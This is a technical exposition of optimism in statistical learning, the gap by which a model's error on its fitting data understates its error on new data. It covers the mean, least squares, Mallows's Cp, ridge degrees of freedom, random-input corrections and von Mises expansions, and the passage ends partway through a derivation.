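# Why models score too well on the data they were fitted to, and how large the gap is

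## Why does a model look better on the data it was fitted to?

In statistics and machine learning, optimism is the amount by which a model's average error is lower on the data it was fitted to than on new data from the same source. A regression line passes closer to the points used to fit it than to points collected later, and a classifier usually mislabels a smaller share of its training cases than of later cases. This happens without any cheating, even when the model describes the source of the data perfectly.

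Statisticians corrected for the effect long before they had a name for it, for example by dividing a sum of squared residuals by something smaller than n. The name comes from the Stanford statistician Bradley Efron. In February 1983, Efron and Gong (1983) wrote of "overoptimism" in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*. By June, Efron (1983) had shortened the word to "optimism" and the symbol to op in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*. Some later work, such as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021), credits the term to Efron (1986), *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, which has the shortest explanation of the effect. A fitting procedure selects a model that lies near the observed points, "which is what fitting means", Efron wrote, so the model looks more accurate on those points than it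 really is.

### Apparent error, true error and the sign of the gap

Take a sample of n observations Z₁, …, Z_n, drawn independently from an unknown distribution P. Each observation may be a single number, or a pair made of some inputs and an outcome. A loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly a model with parameter θ does on the observation z: the squared distance between prediction and outcome, say, or 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label. Fitting turns the sample into a parameter θ̂. For any θ there are two averages to consider:

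R_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; Z_i), the average loss over the sample

R(θ) = E ℓ(θ; Z), the expected loss on a new draw Z from P

The apparent error is R_n(θ̂). Another name for it is the plug-in estimate, because it results from putting the empirical distribution P_n, which gives weight 1/n to each observation, in the place where P belongs. The true error is R(θ̂). Here θ̂ stays fixed at whatever the sample produced, and the expectation runs over the new observation alone. Then

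optimism = R(θ̂) − R_n(θ̂),

true minus apparent, which is positive when the apparent error flatters the model. Efron chose this sign in 1983 and later papers have kept it.

A "new observation" can mean two things. Efron's 1983 definition draws a complete new case, with both inputs and outcome. By 1986 he had switched to drawing new outcomes at the inputs already in the sample, which are easier to predict because the model was fitted at those same inputs. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) calls the first version random-X prediction error and the second fixed-X prediction error. R, as defined above, is the random-X version.

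### Three things a score might be an estimate of

The true error R(θ̂) belongs to one fitted model. Another sample of the same size would have given a different θ̂ and a different true error, and the average of these errors over all possible samples is E R(θ̂). *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) calls R(θ̂) "model risk" and E R(θ̂) "algorithm risk". Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) point out in *Cross-validation* that someone about to deploy a particular model cares about that model's error, while a researcher comparing fitting methods may care more about the average.

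The remaining target is the best-in-class risk R(θ*), where θ* is the parameter that the fitting procedure would reach with unlimited data. This risk does not depend on any sample. A predictor outside the model class may have lower risk. For example, if the true relation is a curve and the model allows only straight lines, θ* gives the best line, but the curve would have lower risk.

People often use these targets interchangeably, usually without harm, because they are close together in large samples. But the distinction matters for optimism, because the distances between the targets are about as large as the gap itself.

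### The minimisation argument

Suppose θ̂ minimises the sample average R_n over all parameters the model allows, and θ* minimises the expected loss R over the same set.

1. In every sample, R_n(θ̂) ≤ R_n(θ*). The fitted parameter has the lowest average loss on these n observations, and θ* is one of the candidates it had to beat.
2. θ* does not depend on the sample, and the average loss of a predictor fixed in advance has no bias, whatever the sample size (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, build their account of benchmarking on this fact). So R_n(θ*) averages out to R(θ*), and the expected apparent error is at most R(θ*).
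3. On new data no parameter in the class beats θ*. Hence R(θ*) ≤ R(θ̂), whichever θ̂ the sample happened to produce.

Put together:

E R_n(θ̂) ≤ R(θ*) ≤ E R(θ̂)

The expected apparent error is below the best-in-class risk, and the expected true error is above it. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a study of a contest to predict film ratings, begins its discussion of overfitting with these inequalities for squared error and notes that they are strict except in degenerate cases.

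The argument holds even if the sample is tiny, the model is wrong and the loss has corners and jumps, but the model must be fitted by minimising the same loss that later scores it. If we fit a classifier by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable) and score it by counting mistakes, the first step fails, because θ* may well make fewer mistakes on the sample than θ̂ does. The same step fails if we add a penalty to the fitting loss. Optimism usually stays positive in such cases, but the argument doesn't guarantee it, and Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) note in *Optimizer's Information Criterion* that in general the bias can take either sign.

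It also helps to split the optimism of a single sample into parts:

R(θ̂) − R_n(θ̂) = [R(θ̂) − R(θ*)] + [R_n(θ*) − R_n(θ̂)] + [R(θ*) − R_n(θ*)]

The first bracket is the extra loss on new data from using θ̂ instead of θ*. The second is the amount by which fitting lowered the sample loss by following chance features of the sample. Neither can be negative. The third depends on whether this sample happened to be easy or hard for θ*. It averages to zero across samples, so the expected optimism is the sum of the expected values of the first two. In any one sample, though, the third can be the largest.

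### The smallest example: estimating a mean

Let the observations be plain numbers X₁, …, X_n with mean μ and variance σ². The model predicts every observation by a single constant θ, under squared loss. The expected loss is

R(θ) = σ² + (θ − μ)²,

so θ* = μ and the best-in-class risk is σ². The constant that minimises the average loss on the sample is the sample mean X̄.

For the true error, put X̄ into R. This gives σ² + (X̄ − μ)². The sample mean has variance σ²/n, so over repeated samples the true error averages

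E R(X̄) = σ²(1 + 1/n).

For the apparent error, write each residual X_i − X̄ as (X_i − μ) − (X̄ − μ), square it, and average over the sample. The deviations X_i − μ average exactly X̄ − μ, so the cross term equals −2(X̄ − μ)². With the remaining square this leaves

R_n(X̄) = (1/n) Σ (X_i − μ)² − (X̄ − μ)²,

and over repeated samples

E R_n(X̄) = σ²(1 − 1/n).

The expected optimism is the difference, 2σ²/n. Using X̄ instead of μ raises the error on new data by (X̄ − μ)² and lowers the apparent error by the same amount, and each change averages σ²/n. Dividing by n − 1 when estimating a variance therefore closes only half of the gap, because it raises the expected apparent error from σ²(1 − 1/n) to σ², the best-in-class risk. Estimating the average error of predicting a new observation by X̄ requires multiplying the apparent error by (n + 1)/(n − 1), which adds 22% at n = 10.

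The sign of the expected optimism depends on whether the prediction moves toward or away from the data. If the prediction is cX̄ for some fixed number c, the same algebra gives an expected optimism of 2cσ²/n. Predicting half the sample mean (c = 1/2) halves the expected optimism, and ignoring the data (c = 0) removes it. With c = −1, the prediction moves away from the data, so the expected optimism is negative and the rule does worse on its own sample than on new observations, on average.

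### Why the gap is of order 1/n

Few models allow algebra this simple, but two ideas extend the calculation to many others. A Taylor expansion approximates a curved function near a chosen point by its value there, plus the slope times the step, plus half the curvature times the square of the step, plus ever smaller terms. The expected loss R is flat at θ*, its lowest point, so the slope term drops out and a small error in the estimate of θ* raises the expected loss by an amount roughly proportional to the square of the error. The sample mean typically misses μ by about σ/√n, so its squared error is about σ²/n.

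An influence function is the rate at which a fitted quantity changes when a little probability moves onto one data point. For the mean μ, moving a fraction ε of the probability onto the point x shifts the result by ε(x − μ), so the influence function is x − μ. In a sample, each observation carries weight 1/n and pulls the fit towards itself, so the apparent error measures its distance from a fit that has already moved towards it. Iyengar and colleagues interpret the bias as the self-influence of the observations, which combines how far each one shifts the parameter with how strongly its own loss responds to that shift.

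### A small bias inside a noisy score

An average of n independent losses has a random error equal to the standard deviation of one loss divided by √n. The gap shrinks like 1/n, which is faster. With σ² = 1 and normally distributed data, the example of the mean gives these values:

| n | Expected apparent error | Expected true error | Gap | Standard deviation of the apparent error | Samples with positive optimism |
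|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.100 | 0.200 | 0.424 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.020 | 0.141 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 52% |

At n = 10 the gap is about half the size of the noise. At n = 1,000 it is less than a twentieth, and the apparent error makes the model look better than it is in only about half of samples. Samples of 1,000 or fewer are common in practice. Eve and colleagues looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public machine learning repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 cases.

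Efron saw the same thing in simulations in 1983. He drew 14 cases from two overlapping groups, fitted a straight-line boundary between the groups from two predictors, and compared the rule's true error rate with its apparent one. Over 100 trials the optimism averaged 0.096 with a standard deviation of 0.113, so a fair number of trials had negative optimism. With five predictors in place of two, the average rose to 0.184 while the spread hardly moved, at 0.099. (The boundary did not come from minimising the count of mistakes, so the inequality above does not cover this case. The average came out positive anyway.)

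The noise also limits what we can learn about a particular model. With normal data, the sample mean is independent of the residuals around it, so we can't tell from the apparent error whether this X̄ landed near μ or far from it. Bates and colleagues note that the same independence holds in ordinary linear regression. Efron conceded in 1986 that we would like to estimate the optimism of the model at hand but can only estimate its expected value.

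Bias matters even when the noise is much larger, partly because noise averages away over many samples and bias does not. A better reason is that people mostly use these scores to compare models. Two models scored on the same sample share much of the sampling noise, so a good part of it cancels in the comparison, but their optimism does not cancel if one has more freedom to fit. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) defines optimism so that this shared noise cancels, by subtracting the best predictor's loss from both errors before taking the difference. For the mean, this leaves 2(X̄ − μ)², which is never negative.

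The gap is smallest when the model fits only a single constant. In least squares with p coefficients, the fixed-X gap is 2pσ²/n, so it grows with p, while the noise in the apparent error does not. With σ² = 1, 1,000 observations and 100 coefficients, the gap is 0.2 and the standard deviation of the apparent error is about 0.04.

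## How large is the gap in least-squares regression?

The sample mean is least squares with a single coefficient, and its gap is 2σ²/n. With p coefficients, the gap is p times as large if we draw new outcomes at the same inputs, and slightly more than that if we draw new inputs too. The calculation for fixed inputs requires no assumptions about the fitting rule, so it also applies to methods other than least squares.

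### The covariance formula

Hold the inputs x₁, …, x_n fixed and let the outcomes be

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i,

where f is an unknown function and the errors ε_i are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance σ². Some rule, of any kind, turns the outcomes into predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷ_n. To get the true error, draw a second outcome y_i′ at each input, from the same distribution as y_i and independent of the whole first set. At one input the two squared errors differ by

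(y_i′ − ŷ_i)² − (y_i − ŷ_i)² = (y_i′² − y_i²) + 2(y_i − y_i′)ŷ_i.

The bracket with the squares averages zero, since y_i and y_i′ have the same distribution. In the other term, y_i′ is independent of ŷ_i, so the product y_i′ŷ_i averages f(x_i) E ŷ_i. This leaves 2(E y_iŷ_i − f(x_i) E ŷ_i), which is twice the covariance of the outcome with its own prediction. Averaging over the n inputs gives

expected optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

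Efron proved a version for binary outcomes in 1986 and extended it in 2004 to a wide family of losses. *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of course notes for the University of Michigan's DATASCI 415, calls the result Efron's covariance formula, and *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* calls it Efron's optimism theorem. It is exact at every sample size, even if the errors aren't normal and the rule is badly wrong about f. The gap depends only on how strongly each outcome affects its own prediction.

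### Least squares and Mallows's Cp

Put the inputs into a matrix X with n rows and p linearly independent columns (a column of ones, if there is an intercept, counts as one of the p). The least-squares predictions are then

ŷ = My, with M = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

M depends on the inputs alone. Outcome i enters its own prediction with weight m_ii, the i-th diagonal entry of M, so Cov(y_i, ŷ_i) = σ²m_ii. The diagonal entries add up to the trace of M. A trace does not change if we move the leading factor to the end, so

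tr(M) = tr((XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX) = tr(I_p) = p,

and the expected optimism is 2pσ²/n.

The weights m_ii, known as leverages, can be very unequal. For a straight line with an intercept, fitted at the inputs 1, 2, …, 10, the leverage is 0.35 at either end and 0.10 in the middle. The expected gap at an end point is 2 × 0.35σ², more than three times the gap in the middle, because the fitted line moves furthest towards the outcomes at its ends.

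If the linear model is correct, the expected apparent error is σ²(1 − p/n) and the expected true error at the same inputs is σ²(1 + p/n), equally far below and above σ². If the model is wrong, both errors rise by the average squared misfit, so the difference between them stays at 2pσ²/n.

In 1973 the statistician Colin Mallows proposed the obvious repair, which is to add the gap back:

Cp = apparent error + 2pσ²/n.

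On average over samples, Cp equals the true error at the observed inputs. It can also help decide whether to add a coefficient. A useless coefficient lowers the apparent error by σ²/n on average but raises the penalty by 2σ²/n, so Cp tends to rise. When σ² is unknown, it is usually estimated by the sum of squared residuals divided by n − p. If that estimate comes from the model being assessed, Cp becomes the apparent error times (n + p)/(n − p). For p = 1, this is the factor (n + 1)/(n − 1) found earlier for the mean.

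Cp is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. In the survey *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Efron fitted a fourth-degree polynomial (five coefficients) to 20 simulated points with noise variance 2. The apparent error was 1.99 and the true error at the same inputs was 2.40. Cp adds 2 × 5 × 2/20 = 1 to give 2.99, which is more than twice the correction needed to close the actual gap of 0.41. The errors in this sample happened to be large. A typical apparent error would have been about 1.5.

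### Effective degrees of freedom

The covariance formula suggests a way to count coefficients for rules that have no obvious number of them. The effective degrees of freedom of a fitting rule are

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i),

so that the expected optimism is always 2σ²df/n. For least squares df = p. For another rule, as *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity* puts it, df is the number of coefficients at which least squares would have the same fixed-X optimism. The number need not be whole. For any rule of the form ŷ = Sy, where the matrix S does not depend on the outcomes, df is the trace of S.

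Ridge regression is the standard example. It minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, for some λ ≥ 0, and its predictions are

ŷ = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Let e₁, …, e_p be the eigenvalues of XᵀX, which measure how widely the inputs spread along p perpendicular directions. In direction j, ridge multiplies the least-squares fit by e_j/(e_j + λ). The trace adds up these factors:

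df = Σ e_j/(e_j + λ).

With λ = 0, every factor is 1 and the gap is again 2pσ²/n, as *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013) also notes. As λ grows, df falls towards zero. Suppose n = 100, p = 10, σ² = 1 and every eigenvalue is 100. Setting λ = 100 halves every factor, so df = 5 and the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If five eigenvalues are instead 190 and the other five are 10, their total is the same, but the same penalty lowers df to 3.7 because ridge shrinks the fit most in the directions where the inputs vary least.

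The count holds when λ is fixed in advance, because choosing λ by looking at the outcomes adds optimism that the trace does not include. The same condition applies to the lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients and sets some of them to exactly zero. With normal errors, the lasso's effective degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. According to *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014), best-subset selection, which searches for the set of inputs with the smallest residuals, is far more optimistic than the lasso for the same expected number of variables.

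### New inputs as well as new outcomes

Fixed inputs suit an experiment in which someone chose the inputs and only the measurements are noisy. In most prediction problems, the next case has new inputs. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) warns that guarantees for one setting do not in general hold in the other. For least squares, though, the two settings can be compared exactly in one case.

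Suppose the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. Suppose also that the model has no intercept and is correct, so f(x) = xᵀθ*, with errors independent of the inputs. For any given X, the expected apparent error is σ²(1 − p/n), which does not depend on X and so stays the same after averaging over the inputs.

For a new case (x₀, y₀), the prediction error is

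y₀ − x₀ᵀθ̂ = ε₀ − x₀ᵀ(θ̂ − θ*).

The two parts are independent, so their expected squares add. The noise contributes σ². Given X, the estimate θ̂ has covariance matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, so the other part contributes σ² tr(C(XᵀX)⁻¹). For normal inputs XᵀX has a Wishart distribution, and the mean of its inverse is C⁻¹/(n − p − 1) as long as n > p + 1. C cancels, the trace of the identity matrix is p, and

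expected true error = σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

Subtracting the apparent error gives

expected optimism = σ²(p/n + p/(n − p − 1)).

Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, write the same quantity as (σ²p/n)(2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)), which separates the fixed-input gap from the surcharge for new inputs. With n = 100 and σ² = 1 the formulas give these values:

| p | Apparent error | True error, same inputs | True error, new inputs | Gap, same inputs | Gap, new inputs |
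|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 1.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.100 | 1.112 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| 25 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 1.338 | 0.500 | 0.588 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 2.020 | 1.000 | 1.520 |

At p = 10, new inputs widen the gap by about 6%. The increase is σ²p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1)), which shrinks like 1/n² when p stays fixed. So the leading term is 2pσ²/n for both fixed and random inputs, and the choice between them matters little until p is a sizeable fraction of n.

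The extra error at new inputs arises because a sample of inputs always spreads too little in some direction, just by chance, so the data give a poor estimate of the slope in that direction. This adds little error at the old inputs, which hardly extend that way, but more at new inputs, which extend further. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that for least squares the expected error at new inputs is never below the expected error at the old ones, whatever the shape of f or the distribution of the inputs. They could not find an equally general proof in the earlier literature. They also found that heavily penalised ridge regression can do better at new inputs than at old ones, so the result does not hold for every method.

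The exact size of the extra gap depends on the inputs being normal. In simulations with n = 100 and p = 50, Rosset and Tibshirani found their formula extremely accurate for normal inputs and very accurate for uniform ones. For inputs with heavy tails (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom), the extra gap was quite a bit larger than the formula predicted.

Cp is easy to adjust for normal inputs by replacing the 2 in its penalty with 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). If σ² is unknown and the usual estimate takes its place, the adjusted score simplifies to

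RSS × (n − 1)/((n − p)(n − p − 1)),

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. John Tukey had arrived at this criterion, called Sp, by 1967. In the example with ten coefficients RSS averages 90, and the formula turns that into 1.112, as it should. Not knowing σ² has a price, however: at p = n/2 the variance of the score is roughly 16 times what it would be with σ² known.

New inputs here are drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. For this reason, Efron warns in his survey against calling the two errors "insample" and "outsample". The average error over new draws of x doesn't indicate the error at one particular x far from the data.

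### When the linear model is wrong

When a model is wrong, its misfit changes the leading term of the gap if the inputs are random. If the inputs are fixed, the misfit has no effect on the gap because it adds equally to both errors. Luo and Zhu (2025) calculate the size of the random-input effect in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*.

Let C now stand for the matrix E[xxᵀ], whatever the distribution of the inputs, and let θ* be the coefficients of the best linear predictor, so that Cθ* = E[xy]. Write e = y − xᵀθ* for what this predictor leaves over. The leftover is uncorrelated with every input by construction, but it need not be independent of them. When n is large,

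θ̂ − θ* ≈ C⁻¹ (1/n) Σ x_i e_i.

The extra loss on new data from using θ̂ in place of θ* is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀC(θ̂ − θ*). Put the approximation in and take the average. The products of different observations vanish, leaving (1/n) E[e² xᵀC⁻¹x]. Fitting lowers the apparent error by the same amount, up to smaller terms, so

expected optimism ≈ (2/n) E[e² · xᵀC⁻¹x].

The factor xᵀC⁻¹x is the squared distance of an input from the origin, measured in units of the inputs' spread, and it averages p. If the size of e is unrelated to that distance, the gap is 2p E[e²]/n and misfit acts like extra noise. If e tends to be larger in size at inputs far from the origin, which have the most leverage on the fit, the gap is larger than 2p E[e²]/n.

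Now split e into noise with constant variance σ² and misfit f(x) − xᵀθ*:

expected optimism ≈ 2pσ²/n + (2/n) E[(f(x) − xᵀθ*)² · xᵀC⁻¹x].

The second term depends on the signal, that is, on the shape of f, and it is zero when f is linear. (Luo and Zhu state in one corollary that the whole expectation vanishes for a linear signal. That is true only of the misfit part, since noise still contributes 2pσ²/n, as their next corollary has it.)

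Their worked example shows how large the signal term can be. It has one standard normal input x, and f(x) is zero for negative x and equal to x for positive x. The best line through the origin has slope 1/2 and differs from f by |x|/2 everywhere. The squared misfit averages 1/4, but weighted by x² it averages 3/4, because the line's error grows with |x|. With noise variance 0.1, the gap is 2(0.1 + 0.75)/n = 1.7/n, which is 8.5 times the gap of 0.2/n for a correct model with one coefficient.

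Luo and Zhu then flatten the bend in f step by step. By the formula, the signal term should fall with the square of the slope on the positive side, and their simulated fits decline in that way. But the agreement can only be in the shape of the curve, because the line in the simulations has an intercept, which by the same formula cuts the 0.75 to about 0.36.

Cp and its adjusted version both omit the signal term, which no table of penalties could supply because it depends on the unknown f. This term is not always small. When Rosset and Tibshirani simulated a nonlinear f with 50 input variables and 100 observations, the fit's squared bias more than doubled between the original input points and new ones.

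### Can the gap be negative?

Luo and Zhu also prove that expected optimism is non-negative for any procedure that minimises the average loss over a set of functions fixed in advance. The comparison with θ* in the previous section leads to the same conclusion, but their proof works without θ*. It uses a second sample of n new cases and a second model fitted to that sample by the same procedure. On the second sample, the second model's average loss is no higher than the first model's. The first model's loss there averages to the expected true error. The second model's loss averages to the expected apparent error, because the two samples have the same distribution.

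This argument also works when the loss includes a fixed penalty, as in ridge regression, a case that the comparison with θ* left open. On either sample, the model fitted to that sample now has a sum of loss and penalty no higher than the other model's. The penalty depends only on the coefficients, which have the same distribution in both samples, so the penalties cancel on average and the inequality between the average losses still holds. Expected optimism is therefore non-negative for ridge regression with a fixed λ.

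Luo and Zhu, however, say that regularisation can make optimism negative. The only term in their ridge formula that can be negative is −λ times the sum of squares of the limiting coefficients. This is the penalty with a minus sign, so the formula appears to count the penalty as part of the apparent error. The term also doesn't shrink as n grows, whereas a gap between true and apparent error should shrink when p is fixed.

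The covariance formula is the better tool for rules that minimise nothing in particular. *Comment*, Zhang's reply to Efron's 2004 article on covariance penalties, examines when the covariances can be negative. When every outcome except y_i is held fixed, ŷ_i is a function of y_i alone. If that function never decreases, the covariance cannot be negative. If it never increases, the covariance cannot be positive, and the apparent error at that point tends to be too high. The argument also covers the other losses in Efron's article, because their covariance formula replaces ŷ_i with a transformed prediction (for example, the log-odds when the loss is the deviance of a binary outcome), and the transformation never reverses the order of two predictions.

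Least squares with any fixed penalty always falls on the positive side. Suppose that the rule gives predictions a for the outcomes y, and predictions b for some other outcomes z. On y, the predictions a do at least as well as b in squared error plus penalty, and on z the reverse holds. Add the two inequalities. The penalties and squares cancel, and what remains is

Σ (y_i − z_i)(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0.

If y and z differ in only one outcome, the prediction for that outcome must either move in the same direction as the outcome or not change. Ridge, the lasso and best-subset selection with a fixed number of inputs all behave this way, so none of them can have a negative covariance between outcome and prediction at any observation.

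A negative covariance needs a rule that moves against the data, as the prediction −X̄ did in the previous section. A more natural example is a forecaster who believes that luck evens out, and who predicts that the next outcome at each input will lie below the overall average by half as much as the last one lay above it:

ŷ_i = ȳ − (y_i − ȳ)/2.

With 100 outcomes that all have the same mean, this rule has −48.5 effective degrees of freedom. Its expected apparent error is 2.23σ², much higher than its expected error of 1.26σ² on new outcomes. Predicting ȳ every time would give a lower expected error on both the old and the new outcomes.

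## How does a von Mises expansion give the leading term?

The covariance formula is exact, but it requires fixed inputs and either squared error or one of the related losses in Efron's 2004 article. Exact formulas rarely exist for other losses or for inputs that vary from sample to sample. We can still find the leading term, using nearly the same calculation for every smooth model. We treat the sample as a distribution P_n close to P, and the fitted model and its score as functions of that distribution.

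### Expanding a quantity that depends on a distribution

Suppose that T assigns a number to every distribution, such as its mean or its variance. To get from T(P) to T(P_n), mix the two distributions:

P_t = (1 − t)P + tP_n, with t running from 0 to 1.

T(P_t) is an ordinary function of the single number t. Its Taylor expansion around t = 0, evaluated at t = 1, is the von Mises expansion, which *Smoothing Effects of Bagging* (2016) gives to all orders. Up to second order it is

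T(P_n) ≈ T(P) + (1/n) Σ_i IF(Z_i) + (1/2n²) Σ_i Σ_j IF₂(Z_i, Z_j).

IF is the influence function of T, and IF₂ is its second-order version, which takes two points. We can choose both to average to zero when any one argument is a fresh draw from P.

The square of the mean shows what the double sum does. If T(P) = μ², then T(P_n) = X̄², and the expansion is exact:

X̄² = μ² + 2μ(X̄ − μ) + (X̄ − μ)².

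The middle term averages to zero. The last term equals (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (X_i − μ)(X_j − μ), a sum over n² pairs. When i and j differ, the two factors are independent, so their product averages to zero. The remaining n pairs, where i = j, are squares that each average σ². The last term therefore averages nσ²/n² = σ²/n, and X̄² exceeds μ² by that amount on average. A fitted model's optimism also comes from the pairs with i = j, but there one factor is the observation's effect on the fit and the other is its effect on the score.

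*On the Asymptotic Distribution of Differentiable Statistical Functions* (von Mises, 1947) introduced the technique to study how statistics behave in large samples. *A Note on Differentials and the CLT and LIL for Statistical Functions* (Boos and Serfling, 1980) adapted it to M-estimators (parameter estimates that minimise an average loss or solve an average equation). So many variants followed that Fernholz, in *Von Mises' Method* (1983), called the field "divergent" and tried to unify it. *Bias and variance reduction techniques for bootstrap information criteria* (Kitagawa and Konishi, 2009) used the functional approach to study corrections for optimism.

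### One distribution for fitting, another for scoring

Let θ(A) be the parameter that the fitting procedure reaches when the data follow the distribution A. Then θ(P) = θ* and θ(P_n) = θ̂. Let m(θ; z) be the loss that scores the model, which may differ from the loss that the procedure minimises. Now define

Ψ(A, B) = the average of m(θ(A); Z) when Z follows B.

Ψ(A, B) is the score of a model fitted on A and scored on B. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation for medical prediction models. The apparent error is Ψ(P_n, P_n) and the true error is Ψ(P_n, P). If the fitting procedure minimises the scoring loss, Ψ(P, P) is the best-in-class risk.

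Both errors have P_n as their first argument, so they differ only in the distribution that scores the model. Expand both around (P, P). Up to second order, four terms can appear:

- the fitting term, the first-order effect of fitting on P_n instead of P;
- the scoring term, the first-order effect of scoring on P_n instead of P;
- the curvature term, the second-order effect of fitting on P_n;
- the mixed term, the further change that comes from doing both at once.

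There is no second-order scoring term, because an average over B is linear in B. The expansions are

apparent error ≈ Ψ(P, P) + fitting + scoring + curvature + mixed

true error ≈ Ψ(P, P) + fitting + curvature

and therefore

optimism ≈ −scoring − mixed.

The fitting and curvature terms cancel in every sample. The scoring term is the sample average of m(θ*; Z_i) minus its expected value, which has mean zero because θ* does not depend on the sample. The expected optimism is therefore minus the expected value of the mixed term, up to smaller terms.

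### Why only n of the n² pairs matter

From here on, IF is the influence function of θ. To first order, fitting on P_n instead of P moves the parameter by (1/n) Σ_j IF(Z_j). This changes the loss at a point z by the dot product of that movement with ∇m(z), the gradient of m(θ; z) with respect to θ at θ*. The mixed term is the average of this change over the sample minus its average over P:

mixed term = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j [∇m(Z_i) − E∇m(Z)] · IF(Z_j).

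Observation j moves the fit and observation i scores it. If i and j are different observations, they are independent, so the product averages to the product of two averages, both zero. If i = j, the product averages E[∇m(Z)·IF(Z)]. (Subtracting E∇m(Z) makes no difference to this average, because IF averages to zero.) There are n such pairs, and the sum is divided by n², so

expected optimism ≈ −(1/n) E[∇m(Z)·IF(Z)].

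Iyengar and colleagues prove this formula for a wide class of fitting procedures. Takano and colleagues derive an equivalent one with the opposite sign, because they subtract the true error from the apparent one. They also link it to Efron's covariance formula, because the leading term is a covariance between the sample's effect on the fit and its effect on the score.

The gradient ∇m(z) points in the direction that increases the loss at z fastest. An observation usually moves the parameter the other way, which makes the dot product negative and the optimism positive. An observation that moves the parameter at right angles to its own gradient contributes nothing.

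The argument also shows why independence matters. Suppose someone accidentally enters every case twice, so that the n rows contain only n/2 different cases. Each row then belongs to two pairs with a non-zero average, one with itself and one with its duplicate, so there are 2n such pairs instead of n, and the leading term doubles.

The contributions from pairs of different observations average to zero over repeated samples, but in any one sample their sum is typically of order 1/n, like the leading term. For the sample mean with normal data, the mixed term's standard deviation is 1.4 times its average. For least squares with p coefficients, normal errors and fixed inputs, the ratio is √(2/p), or 0.14 with 100 coefficients. So with many coefficients, the mixed term is nearly the same in every sample, and most of the variation in optimism comes from the scoring term.

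### When the model minimises the loss that scores it

To use the formula, we need the influence function of θ. Suppose the procedure minimises the average of a loss ℓ(θ; z). The textbook chapter *Functional Delta Method* derives the influence function by differentiating the equation that defines the estimate, as follows.

1. At θ*, the expected gradient of ℓ is zero.
2. Move a fraction t of the probability onto the point z. The new parameter θ_t then solves (1 − t) E∇ℓ(θ_t; Z) + t∇ℓ(θ_t; z) = 0.
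3. Differentiate with respect to t at t = 0. The expected gradient changes at the rate H·IF(z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at θ*. The point z adds ∇ℓ(θ*; z). The sum of these two must be zero.

Hence

IF(z) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*; z).

If ℓ is also the scoring loss, then ∇m and ∇ℓ are the same, and the general formula becomes (1/n) E[∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ]. A single number is equal to its own trace, and we can move the leading factor in a trace to the end, so

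expected optimism ≈ tr(H⁻¹V)/n,

where V = E[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the gradient at θ*. V describes how much the observations disagree about which way the parameter should move. H is the curvature that holds the parameter in place. Noisy gradients and weak curvature both widen the gap.

We can check this on linear regression. With squared error and residual e = y − xᵀθ*, the gradient is −2xe, so H = 2C and V = 4E[e²xxᵀ], where C = E[xxᵀ]. Then tr(H⁻¹V) = 2E[e²·xᵀC⁻¹x], which is the random-input result of the previous section, including the effect of a wrong model.

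The formula can also be checked on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Takano and colleagues used this loss to score two logistic regressions fitted to records of 2,188 heart-attack patients, 135 of whom died within 30 days. The resampling estimates of the gap were 0.0047 for the model with 8 predictors and 0.0090 for the one with 17. If a logistic model is correct, H equals V, so the trace is the number of coefficients. These models have 9 and 19 coefficients (including one for the intercept and, in the larger model, two for smoking). Dividing by 2,188 gives 0.0041 and 0.0087, which are close to the resampling estimates and require no refitting.

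### The same result from a Taylor expansion in θ

When the fitting loss is also the scoring loss, we can get the same answer by expanding in the parameter, without using functions of distributions. We write d = θ̂ − θ*.

1. The expected loss R is flat at θ*, so R(θ̂) ≈ R(θ*) + ½dᵀHd.
2. The sample loss R_n is flat at θ̂, and for large n its curvature is close to H. Going from θ̂ back to θ* therefore raises it by about the same amount: R_n(θ*) ≈ R_n(θ̂) + ½dᵀHd.
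3. The covariance matrix of d is approximately H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, since d is roughly an average of n influence functions. So dᵀHd averages tr(H·H⁻¹VH⁻¹)/n = tr(H⁻¹V)/n.

Because R_n(θ*) averages R(θ*), this gives

expected apparent error ≈ R(θ*) − tr(H⁻¹V)/2n

expected true error ≈ R(θ*) + tr(H⁻¹V)/2n

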